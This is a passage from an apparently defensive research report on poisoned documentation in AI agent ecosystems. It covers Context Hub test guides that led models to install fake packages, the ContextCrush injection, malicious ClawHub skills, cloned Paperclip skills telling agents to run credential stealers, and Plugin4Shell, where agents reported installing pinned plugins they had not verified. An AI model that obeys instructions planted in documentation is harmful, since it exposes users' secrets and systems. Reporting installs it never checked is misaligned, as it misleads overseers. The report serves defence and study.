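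A bigger problem is that the agent's instructions required it always to consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps in the documentation, so an agent that added the package was doing what it had been told. Normal use is similar, though not identical. Context Hub offers a skill that teaches agents to use the service, and an automated audit at skills.sh, a directory of skills, found that this skill directs agents to treat the pages they fetch as an authority and has nothing to separate a page's text from instructions. Still, relying on a page for facts about an API is not quite the same as carrying out every step on it. Shmueli didn't try a milder prompt, so we can't tell how much of Haiku's 100% was due to the wording.

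The tests also don't show why Opus behaved so differently on the two tasks. Shmueli suggests that models are more cautious about Plaid because it is less familiar, and that a fake package is more plausible among the many real ones for Stripe. He adds that this is an observation and not a controlled comparison, because the two guides differed in structure. The requests also differed, since the user told the agent to follow the documentation in the Stripe task but only to get the documentation and set up the project in the Plaid task.

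Shmueli tested three models, all from one company, in March 2026. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests that July, attacks on two newer Claude models succeeded less than 2% of the time, so repeating Shmueli's experiment today might give much lower numbers. But Shaikh and Montaruli counted malicious tool calls, and a model that refuses those might still copy a fake package from an installation guide.

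Finally, the experiment started after the step where a maintainer would have merged the page, so nobody knows whether the maintainers would have accepted either guide. Shmueli could hardly have tested this without putting real users at risk.

### The maintainers' response

Other people had noticed security problems before Shmueli published. One of them filed a detailed report on 12 March 2026, and the project assigned it to a core team member, who had not replied publicly by the time of Shmueli's audit on 20–23 March. Three pull requests with security fixes were also waiting for a first review, including one that would check whether a page's content was intact. Shmueli chose not to submit his own findings as a pull request because these had gone unanswered.

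He also writes that the project had no security policy and no documented way to report a vulnerability. This claim may be out of date or mistaken, because Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*, an automatic record of the project's files, listed a security policy on 20 March, the first day of the audit.

The maintainers do not appear to have published a response to the tests or announced a fix. In *context-hub* (2026), an audit dated 6 May, the security company Snyk still rated the skill medium risk because outside text could directly influence what an agent did.

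### ContextCrush

A month earlier, Context7, a similar service run by Upstash, had dealt with a similar flaw. Context7 supplies coding agents with current documentation for software libraries, and its MCP server has had more than 8 million downloads. It let library maintainers add "custom rules" that advised AI assistants on how to interpret the documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 passed these rules on unchanged. Researchers at Noma Labs, who discovered the flaw and named it ContextCrush, showed that a poisoned entry could make an assistant send a developer's secret files to an attacker and then delete local files.

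Context7 would have been easier to attack than Context Hub. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and write rules for it, whereas a Context Hub page needs a maintainer's approval. The rules were also designed as instructions, so an agent would likely follow them.

The same design probably made the flaw easier to fix, because Upstash could filter one field without touching the documentation. Noma disclosed the problem on 18 February. Upstash started work the next day and released a fix on 23 February that cleaned up the rules and added other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

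Context Hub has no separate field to filter. Shmueli recommends that its build program scan pages for executable instructions and packages it can't verify. Checking that every package exists would have caught both of his guides, but would miss a malicious package that someone had published.

Infosecurity Magazine called ContextCrush critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* (2026), the official vulnerability record from August, gave it 6.4 out of 10, a medium score. The score rates the damage to Context7 itself as none and the damage to other systems as high. A documentation service can work normally while the agents that read it do harm, so its operator may not notice a problem.

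Both cases concern text that an agent reads during a task, so neither is evidence about training. There is also no public sign that a developer has trained a model on pages from either service, though it would not be surprising if one had. Context Hub's pages are public and permissively licensed, and Ng wrote in his letter proposing a Stack Overflow for agents that the original had become a great source of training data.

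## What attacks on package registries show

The packages in Shmueli's guides were harmless because they didn't exist, but anyone could have created them. A person needs only an email address to publish on PyPI or npm, the main JavaScript registry. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Past attacks on PyPI and npm are some guide to what will happen to registries of tools and skills, because these are open in much the same way.

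### Four ways into a registry

Typosquatting means publishing under a name that people easily mistake for a trusted one. Nikolai Tschacher tested it for his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg in 2015 and 2016. He uploaded harmless packages under 214 names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. An algorithm that produces likely misspellings generated 166 of the names, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*.

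Installing one of the packages ran a small program that sent Tschacher basic facts about the computer and warned the user that this was probably the wrong package (Edge, 2016, *Typosquatting in package repositories*). In about two months, he received 45,334 requests from 17,289 different addresses, according to his own account, quoted in *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016). PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. In 43% of cases, the installer had administrative rights, so a malicious package could have taken over the whole computer.

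These numbers are better evidence than download counts, because each address belonged to a machine that had run a stranger's code. They aren't a count of people, though, because automated systems probably made some of the installations. About a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could identify belonged to Amazon's cloud service. He also collected wrong names that users had already tried, such as shortened names of real packages, and registered some of them for the second half of the experiment. These also drew many installations, so misremembering a name can be as dangerous as mistyping it.

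Typosquatting is still common. *CHASE* (2026) reports that PyPI temporarily suspended new uploads in March 2024 after somebody published many malicious packages with misleading names. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) built *ConfuGuard*, which detects confusing package names in six registries. In its first three months of commercial use, analysts confirmed that 301 of the packages it flagged were real attacks. The system in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious packages of all kinds a day, or about one in a thousand of those examined. The true share is higher if the system missed any.

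Some attackers wait before making a package malicious. Jiang and colleagues found that in 13.3% of 240 confirmed cases on npm, the package turned malicious five or more days after its release. They also examined 601 packages that had suspicious names but no known malware, and judged that 137 were probably meant for later attacks. Nobody can check that judgement until the packages change, but it means that a clean scan on the day of release is weak evidence that a package will stay safe.

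Attackers can exploit confusion between private and public package names. A company may use a package that exists only on its own servers. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, the company's software may fetch that one instead. The security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed this in 2021, after getting his own harmless code to run inside dozens of large companies. Churilov points out that the package manager makes the substitution silently, so a developer who typed the name correctly could still get the wrong package.

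An attacker can also take over a trusted account and publish under its real name. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* dates one such attack on npm to 8 September 2025. A single phishing email gave the attacker control of more than 18 packages with almost 2 billion downloads a week, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. That figure is the packages' normal traffic, so it shows how far the attack could have reached, but far fewer people must have installed a malicious version.

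The slowest method is to become a maintainer. In 2018, the developer of event-stream, a popular npm package that he no longer used, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The volunteer did some ordinary maintenance and then added a second package, which later carried code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. The attack on XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, took longer. A contributor did useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in 2024 released versions containing a backdoor. In both cases, the attacker had earned the right to publish, so a check on the publisher's identity or permissions would have found nothing wrong.

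### Package names that models invent

Language models often recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for developers, or their agents, to install the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues (2024) checked 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models for invented packages. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found rates from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others.

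The comparison between the two years is rough. Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher, largely because they mistakenly counted names that were correct in the code but differed from the name of the package. The 2024 figures may contain similar errors, in which case commercial models haven't necessarily improved. Churilov also tested models that answered from memory, and an agent that looks packages up first should invent fewer names.

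All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered just one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Human typing errors are less predictable, and Tschacher needed many names to catch them. Churilov suggests that the companies' training data contains the same tutorials and documentation, some of which call a package by an informal or mistaken name. If this is right, wrong documentation on the public web has already changed what several widely used models do, without any attack. But the models may instead have learned the same naming patterns and applied them too broadly, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

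Attackers don't seem to have made much use of these names so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Throughout that time, Churilov had accidentally left online a list of the names that all five models invented. The names on the list were registered no more often than the rest, although the comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

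Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces an invented package name, `react-codeshift`, to a set of 47 AI-written skills that somebody added to a GitHub repository in October 2025. The name blends those of two real tools. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained instructions to run `react-codeshift`, nearly all of them direct copies. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name himself and published an empty package under it.

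The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. After that it had one to four a day, whereas an unused package would have had none. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills. That is the most likely explanation, but a download by an agent looks the same in the figures as one by a person who copied the command. Nobody intended or suffered any harm. The episode shows that an unchecked line of documentation can spread without anyone promoting it.

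### The fake Postmark server

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service that sends email for businesses, had published the code of its official MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. A developer copied that code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The package worked normally until version 1.0.16, which added one line that secretly sent a copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

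The attack relied on a name that people knew from one place and that was still free in another. A similar attack followed in June 2026, when a malicious npm package took the shortened name of an official MCP server for the Postgres database, according to *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If that is correct, all 15 harmless versions appeared within two days. These dates cast doubt on Koi's account, in which developers had long trusted the tool, recommended it to their teams and relied on it every day before the malicious version appeared.

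The number of victims is just as uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi called this a guess, but others repeated the numbers with less caution. Paubox, an email company, reports a total of 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life. Most of these may have been automatic. Eriksen found that a new package normally gets 60 to 100 automatic downloads on its first day. If each of the 16 versions attracted that many, these downloads would account for 960 to 1,600 of the total. Nobody has checked this. Some people may well have lost email, but none of these accounts identifies a victim.

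The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted them (The Hacker News, 2025). This stopped new installations but did not remove the malicious version from computers that already had it.

This was a truthful description of a malicious program. The agent called the right tool with the right arguments, and the program itself carried out the theft. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers have reached MCP users through package registries, but it is not an example of tool poisoning.

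### Malice and flaws in public skills

Attackers have used the text of skills more directly. In February 2026, Snyk published an audit of 3,984 skills, nearly all from the registry ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Technical Report*. They scanned the skills with a mixture of fixed rules and language models, then read some of the flagged ones by hand. The audit produced three numbers that are easy to confuse:

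- 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, as confirmed by a person. They stole passwords, installed malware or did similar harm.
- 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one problem that the scanner rated critical, such as a download from an unfamiliar source.
- 1,467 skills (36.8%) had some security flaw, according to Snyk's announcement. Many of these were honest skills that handled passwords carelessly or read web pages that an attacker could alter.

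The headline of Snyk's announcement (2026) presents the last figure as "1467 Malicious Payloads", which the text below it contradicts. A skill that reads public web pages gives an attacker an opening, but its author has done nothing wrong, and the skill often needs to read those pages to do its job.

There were probably more than 76 malicious skills, because the team didn't have time to read every flagged skill. But a malicious skill republished under another name counts again, and one publisher produced more than 40 skills to a single pattern, so far fewer than 76 people or groups may have been responsible. One entry imitated ClawHub's command-line program, and a variant of that entry had nearly 100 installations when Snyk wrote *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*.

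Other companies got very different results. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender put the malicious share of skills at about 17% in the first weeks of OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves. Koi counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub and later 824. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET examined a far larger collection.

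| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, early February 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

Bitdefender, Koi and Snyk examined the same ecosystem within weeks of each other, so most of the gap between 17% and 1.9% must come from their methods. Snyk counted only cases that a person had confirmed. ESET's low share probably reflects a much wider collection, in which a surge in malicious uploads to one registry in one month matters less. All these companies sell security products, so they have some reason to prefer larger numbers. Even the lowest share amounts to thousands of malicious skills.

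### Clones that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the clearest case of poisoned documentation in real use. An attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills. On 2 July 2026, the attacker created a GitHub organization with a name similar to the real one's and copied the whole Paperclip repository into it. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals.

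On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide to the skills and described it as the only supported way to install Paperclip. The guide instructed agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys from the computer. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred agents to the guide only for installation, so anyone who read just the first page of a skill would have seen nothing strange.

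By 2 August, the skills had more than 1.7 million installs combined. Zenity Labs warns against reading this as the number of users, because the counter includes repeat installations, the total adds up several skills from one repository, and some of the installs date from before the skills became malicious. The number of victims is unknown. One of the skills already had 2,264 installs in the earliest record, three days after the attacker created the clone. That is surprisingly quick for an unknown copy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already warned that publishers can inflate such counts, though Zenity Labs doesn't accuse the attacker of doing so.

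The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Outside researchers spotted one in less than two hours and the other within an hour. The skills remained malicious for three weeks, until Zenity Labs reported them. The companies hosting them then took them down within 12 hours. This is only one case, but it is a rare direct comparison because the same person was trying to steal the same secrets in the same month. Over years of attacks, PyPI has built up a community of people who scan new uploads.

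Even on PyPI, detection isn't always quick. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024.

At the Black Hat security conference that August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of other malicious skills. One had more than 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months. Another led the researchers to hundreds of empty packages, whose names somebody had apparently reserved for later use.

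### Where the comparison holds

Attackers use misleading names in much the same way in both kinds of registry. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant of typosquatting for registries in which the publisher's name is part of the package's name. The attacker imitates the publisher's name and leaves the rest unchanged, as in the Paperclip clone. Skills may be more exposed than packages because people copy them between repositories, and the original publisher's name can be lost.

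Package registries and agent registries both have weak identity checks. ClawHub required a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Snyk, and did not review submissions. The account rule is slightly stricter than the email address that PyPI and npm ask for, but an attacker can wait a week. None of the attackers on MCP servers and skills described here needed to steal an account or spend years becoming a maintainer. Those methods may become more common if agent registries improve their checks, because publishing from a new account would be harder.

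Popularity is a poor substitute for review. In February 2026, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but by July the cloned Paperclip skills had reached eighth place on the site's trending list, and Zenity's other find was among the 150 most popular skills on one of the largest registries. Xu and colleagues used a registry's usage figures to guide their choice of servers for the Toucan training dataset, so an attacker who inflated a server's count might have got more of its documentation into the dataset.

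### Where it breaks down

Unlike a malicious package, which does the same thing on every computer that can run it, a malicious text has an effect only if a model acts on it. The tests by Shaikh and Montaruli showed that models differ widely in how often they do so. An attacker who writes documentation therefore can't be sure of the result, and a defender who tests a text on one model learns little about how others will respond. A paragraph of plausible English also contains no code for existing code scanners to check.

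So far, attackers have mostly used text to deliver ordinary malware. All 76 malicious skills in Snyk's audit involved malicious code, and 91% also contained planted instructions. These percentages may partly reflect the detection method, because the scanner would have been less likely to flag a skill that did harm through words alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a harmful skill can consist entirely of ordinary language, so its author needs no deep technical knowledge. Unit 42 adds that a skill can use any files and accounts the agent can, because nothing separates it from the agent's permissions.

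Typosquatting also depends on somebody reading or typing a name. An agent that searches a registry itself may choose a tool by its description, and Faghih and colleagues found that promotional wording strongly affects this choice. An attacker can therefore give a tool an original name, which would pass a check for confusing names, and a description that suits many requests. Where users install every server by hand, a person still sees the name once, so the older defences still help to some extent.

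The largest difference between malicious packages and poisoned documentation is that documentation is harder to recall after discovery. A registry can delete a package within hours and publish a warning with its exact name and version, so that other people's software can check for it. Zenity Labs cautions that copies of the Paperclip instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines. Destefanis and colleagues found that exact copies of skill files are common, so deleting one entry may leave many others.

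Deleting a text doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Churilov's models suggested at least 23 package names that had belonged to malware, even though npm or PyPI had already removed those packages. This doesn't prove that the models learned the names from anything the attackers wrote, because an attacker and a model can independently come up with the same plausible name.

Malicious skills may already be in training data. The K2 Team's roughly 400,000 skill records came partly from ClawHub. If ESET's rate of one in 300 applied, more than 1,300 of them would have been malicious before the team removed duplicates. The number could be much lower if the registries had already deleted the worst entries, or higher if many of the records came from ClawHub in February. It is also unclear whether malicious records would have had any effect, since the team used the records mainly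 as a source of ideas for tasks.

The known attacks on agents' registries aimed to steal passwords, email and money, which an attacker can get within days. Poisoning a model through its training data takes months and may never work, so most criminals have little reason to try. A more patient attacker might, and would leave much less evidence. The Paperclip clones were detected because they contacted the attacker's server, which an entry written only to be collected for training would not need to do.

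## Provenance and changes after approval

The Paperclip clones were identical to honest skills when they reached skills.sh, and the attacker added the malicious guide about a week later. A reviewer who approved them on the first day would have made no mistake, but the approval would soon have been worthless. Provenance can help to answer three questions about tool documentation:

- Who published it?
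- Is it the text that somebody reviewed?
- Has it changed since the agent last loaded it?

Provenance can't show whether the text is safe. An attacker can publish a harmful page under their own name and never edit it, and its provenance record will still be accurate.

### How hashes, signatures, namespaces and attestations work

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called its hash. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and a good function makes it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. Suppose a reviewer approves the weather tool's documentation and stores its hash. When an application later fetches the documentation, it computes the hash of the fetched text and loads the text only if the two hashes match. A match establishes that the text is the one the reviewer approved, but it doesn't identify the author.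 An application can also store the hash the first time it loads a page, which reveals later changes even if nobody reviewed the page.

To sign documents digitally, the publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature from H(d), and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but it identifies the publisher only if readers can reliably find out whose key it is. A signature also doesn't replace a stored hash, because the publisher can later sign a different text and that signature will be valid too.

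A verified namespace ties the first part of a tool's name to an account or a web domain. To publish under a domain, the publisher has to put a value chosen for the check in the domain's public settings or on its website, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Once the registry finds the value, it accepts names that begin with that domain. This identifies a tool's publisher only by account or domain, so the owner of a domain that looks like a famous company's would also pass.

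Reviewers usually read source code, but users often install a package that an automated service built from that code. The service can sign a build attestation, which states that a package with a certain hash came from a particular version of a particular repository. A user checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the downloaded package, and confirms that the repository is the expected one. In the XZ Utils attack, part of the backdoor was in the released archive but not in the public source code, and attestations make such differences harder to hide. A text-only skill may have no build step, in which case a hash of its files serves much the same purpose.

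### What the registries check

The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025. Its code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists four ways for publishers to prove their right to a name: logging in to GitHub, publishing from GitHub's automated build service, and proving control of a domain through either its settings or its website. On npm and PyPI, the right to a name starts with a user account instead.

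| | Official MCP registry | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Must control the GitHub account or domain in the server's name | Must control an authorized account or build process | Must control an authorized account or build process |
| Changes to a published version | The entry's metadata can't change | The package can't change | Existing files can't change |
| Link to source code | No check of the source, but the listed package must name the server | Optional build attestations, since 2023 | Optional attestations, since November 2024 |
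| Malicious content | Left to package registries and other catalogues | Scanning, but no review before publication | Scanning, but no review before publication |

The attestations are optional, and neither npm's nor Python's standard installer checked them automatically when the registries introduced them. So they mainly help users and companies that choose to check them.

If an entry in the MCP registry lists an npm package, the package's metadata must contain the server's name, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Only someone who can publish the package can add that name, so an outsider can't claim someone else's package. The developer of the fake Postmark server could not have listed it under Postmark's domain, but could have listed it under their own GitHub account. Anyone who installed the package directly from npm would have bypassed the check.

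According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry leaves malware scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI, and to the catalogues that copy its entries. Tool poisoning can go undetected under this arrangement, because package registries look mainly for harmful code and a poisoned description may come with none.

An unchangeable registry entry doesn't guarantee that a server's tool descriptions will stay the same. Publishers must submit a new version to update an entry and, according to the Model Context Protocol project's FAQ, can't delete old versions. But the entry describes the server as a whole, and an agent gets the descriptions of individual tools from the running server. Those descriptions normally stay the same if the server is a package fixed at one version, but a publisher who runs the server on their own computers can rewrite them at any time without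 changing the registry entry.

An application can detect changes made after approval by hashing every tool's name, description and schema when the user approves the server, then comparing the hashes each time the server sends its tool list. This check would have revealed the edit in Microsoft's example of the finance team's invoice tool. However, it would also interrupt users whenever an honest publisher corrected a sentence, which leads to approval fatigue. It also would not detect changes in how the publisher's program handles the data it receives.

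When somebody reports a bad entry, the registry's maintainers can block it and remove it from public access, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced at launch. This protects people who haven't installed the server yet.

### Links to pages that somebody else controls

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that in 2022 an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains to gain control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the largest lists of captioned image addresses.

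One recommended defense is for dataset compilers to publish a hash with every web address so that developers can discard anything that doesn't match. But this also discards files with harmless changes. If a website shrinks its images to save space, the hashes no longer match and the dataset loses them.

Copying the content itself avoids the problem of lapsed domains, but the copy can still be poisoned. Wikipedia, for example, publishes complete copies of its text at intervals. A malicious edit made just before a copy would remain in it even if volunteers reversed the edit minutes later. In the same paper, the researchers estimated that an attacker could affect 6.5% of articles this way if Wikipedia took no other precautions. A registry crawl has the same weakness, since it preserves whatever the registry contains that day.

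Skills contain links too. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the company Manifold Security's discovery that some placeholder domains, the made-up addresses people use in examples, led to scams. The domains appeared in 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. The counts don't show how many agents or people followed the links. The people who wrote these files may simply have invented an address without checking whether anyone owned it. A hash check would not catch the problem, because the skill itself would be unchanged.

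### The June 2026 skill test

In a test published on 22 June 2026, the security company AIR wrote a skill for designing web pages that linked to setup instructions on a site AIR controlled. At first, the link led to the genuine documentation of a Google design tool. A popular collection of skills accepted the submission after a few days, and AIR advertised the skill on Instagram. Once people had installed it, AIR changed the page behind the link so that agents would download and run a small program, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else (The Hacker News, 2026).

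The skill's own files didn't have to change, because the new instructions were on a page the skill linked to. Even if the user had pinned the version, checked the hash every day and confirmed the publisher's identity, the agent would still have followed those instructions. Scanners passed the skill because they examined only the files in the package.

AIR, which was about to launch its own marketplace, says the program reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that figure, but the method is better established. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the submission, its review and the skill file through public GitHub records, and found the file still available three months later. He notes that most of the skill was good engineering practice and that its main problem was the address.

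To close this gap, a registry could ban outside links, or require authors to include the linked pages in the skill so that one hash covers everything. But authors link to outside documentation because it stays up to date, and an included copy would gradually become outdated, which is the problem Ng built Context Hub to fix. Agents could instead be allowed to read linked pages but not install anything from them without the user's approval. This keeps the information current, but it depends on the user making a good decision.

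### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR disclosed a different failure, in which pinning itself didn't work. Coding agents can install plugins, packages that may combine skills, commands and connections to MCP servers. Marketplaces often pin a plugin to a commit hash, which identifies one snapshot of its repository. After someone has reviewed that snapshot, the agent should install only that snapshot.

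AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but didn't confirm that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent reported that it had installed the approved version. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without the user doing anything.

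The agents did not compare H(d′) with H(d), so the fix is small. After downloading, the agent checks whether what is on the disk matches the pin and stops if it doesn't. AIR told the companies in June and published its findings on 17 September. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents. Constantin (2026), a news report also titled *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot and that Google decided to retire Gemini CLI without repairing it.

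The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, which is the main threat that pinning a version is meant to protect against. Attackers have gained that control by stealing accounts, and AIR reports that they can also take over the repositories behind existing skills. By the company's own count, 925 skills were affected, and 134,000 agents used them. AIR overstates its case in calling Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, since ContextCrush had exposed a flaw in how agents receive documentation seven months earlier.

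Many installations are not pinned to a fixed version or hash. Red Hat's security advice on Claude Code plugins (2026) describes unpinned updates, where a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. It also notes that one component often calls another. A skill may run a command that starts a script that contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the original installation. A pin on the skill protects the user only if it also covers the rest of that chain.

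### How often honest skills change

If approval applies to one version, each new version needs another review. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers the histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub from September 2025 to April 2026. They contain 750,898 commits (saved changes), or about nine per skill, which gives some idea of how much work these reviews would involve.

The researchers started with 296,051 candidate files and kept only skills with more than three commits, so these skills changed more than most. Before that filter, more than a third of the skills had fewer than two valid commits, which means many skills would need only one review. Even among the skills they kept, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after creation, while 4% changed more than 20 times. Most of the skills that changed often were large packages tied to a software project, which had to change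 when the project did.

The study covers 235 days, with an average of about 3,200 commits a day. If each commit took five minutes to review, checking them all would take about 33 people working eight hours a day, with no days off. A large company could afford that, but the skills in the study are a small fraction of the 3.8 million files that Destefanis and colleagues collected.

In 83.1% of cases, the next change to a skill came within a week of the previous one. A registry could therefore save work by waiting until a skill had gone a week without changes and then reviewing the accumulated edits together. On the study's figures, this would cut the number of reviews to roughly a quarter, which would take about nine full-time reviewers. Users would get new versions, including urgent corrections, at least a week late.

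Reviewers could also read only what had changed. This would have worked well on the Paperclip clones, because a list of changes would have shown reviewers the new setup guide.

Deciding which changes to review is harder. Among the most actively maintained skills, 40.0% of changes to components affected the workflow, the part that tells an agent what to do. Of all labelled changes, 9.38% were meant to help agents find and select the skill, for instance by adding situations in which to use it. An attacker would edit the same parts, so a registry can't safely exempt them from review.

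Users who stay on an old version until a new one is reviewed miss repairs in the meantime, but this may matter less for security than it seems. Huang, Cao and colleagues scanned skills before and after 876 commits that were meant to improve security. Cisco's scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the commits and more after 12.5%. For Snyk's scanner, the figures were 10.8% and 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, so these results don't prove that most of the repairs failed, but a newer version isn't automatically safer.

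### Tracing a bad entry through training data

Unlike people who run agents, training developers don't need up-to-date documentation, so they can copy a registry once and work from the frozen copy for months. For each entry, they would store the text, its hash, the address it came from, the publisher, the version and the date. They should compute the hash from the text on their own disk, because the version they receive may not be the one they requested, as Plugin4Shell illustrates.

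It is harder to record which training examples each entry was used to produce. Let S(e) be the set of hashes of all the documentation that any model read while producing training example e. These models include the one that wrote the task, the teacher, any simulator that produced the tools' replies, and the judge. S(e) also covers documentation for tools that the teacher could have used but didn't. If an entry with hash b turns out to be malicious, the developer removes every example for which S(e) contains b.

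Removing an average server's examples from a dataset like Toucan would lose only 0.2% of the data. Even without a record of which examples came from the server, a developer could find many of them by searching for its tool descriptions. This search doesn't work for a pipeline like K2-Horizon's, which randomized some of the descriptions. Hashes can also be used to find exact copies under other names, and such copies are common among skills. A copy with one altered word has a different hash, so finding it requires a search for similar texts.

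If a model has already learned from the examples, the developer also has to go back to a saved version from before the affected stage and repeat the training from there. Repeating the last round of fine-tuning may take hours or days, while repeating pretraining could mean redoing almost the entire project. Even a developer who kept good records might decide not to repeat pretraining because of a doubtful entry.

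The record is also much less useful if the entry influenced a teacher model's weights. Every example the teacher generated could then carry some of the effect, and the developer would have to either discard them all or test for the particular behaviour. Few developers could identify the problem, because teachers often come from other companies that don't publish their training data.

When a dataset passes between developers, its publisher should also include a hash of every documentation entry. If an entry turned out to be malicious, the publisher could announce its hash, and everyone with a copy of the dataset could remove the affected examples. Package registries already issue warnings by name and version. The K2 Team recorded the version of each public dataset it used, so it could identify which datasets to check but not which examples to remove.

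Government advice supports most of these measures. In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that developers track where data came from and how it moves through an AI system. They advise using hashes to detect changes, requiring people to sign their revisions to a dataset, and keeping the history in a signed, append-only record. The guidance also discusses the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. It is voluntary and covers AI data in general, so developers must decide for themselves what counts as a source when a model has rewritten a contributor's tool description.

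All this record-keeping begins to help only after someone has found the bad entry. It shortens the cleanup and does nothing to start it.

### Using only official or synthetic specifications

A developer could avoid much of this work by refusing text from strangers. The agencies advise using authoritative sources where possible, which for tool documentation would mean specifications published by the company that runs the service. Shmueli's LAP takes this approach for documentation that agents read during a task. Official specifications have an identifiable publisher with a reputation to protect, and a verified domain can confirm the publisher's identity. An attacker can still take over the publisher's account, but that is harder than opening a new one.

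A model trained only on large companies' specifications would get little practice with many of the tools that agents use. Individual programmers publish these tools, and their servers have no official source apart from the programmer.

A language model invents synthetic specifications, so they have no outside publisher. Kimi K2's developers used this approach for most of their tools, so it works at scale. Public text can still influence the specifications, because the model learned from it. The models in Churilov's study all suggested the same 104 nonexistent packages, and a model could put such a name into a specification as easily as into code.

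Invented documentation may also be too complete. Of the skills that Huang, Cao and colleagues examined, 28.9% lacked an explanation of when to use the skill, 64.8% had no steps for checking the result, and about half had no advice on what to do after a failure. An agent has to cope with such gaps, and it won't learn how from specifications that never have them. Developers could leave things out on purpose, but they would have to guess which omissions are realistic. No published experiment seems to compare models trained on contributed, official and synthetic documentation with everything else held equal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

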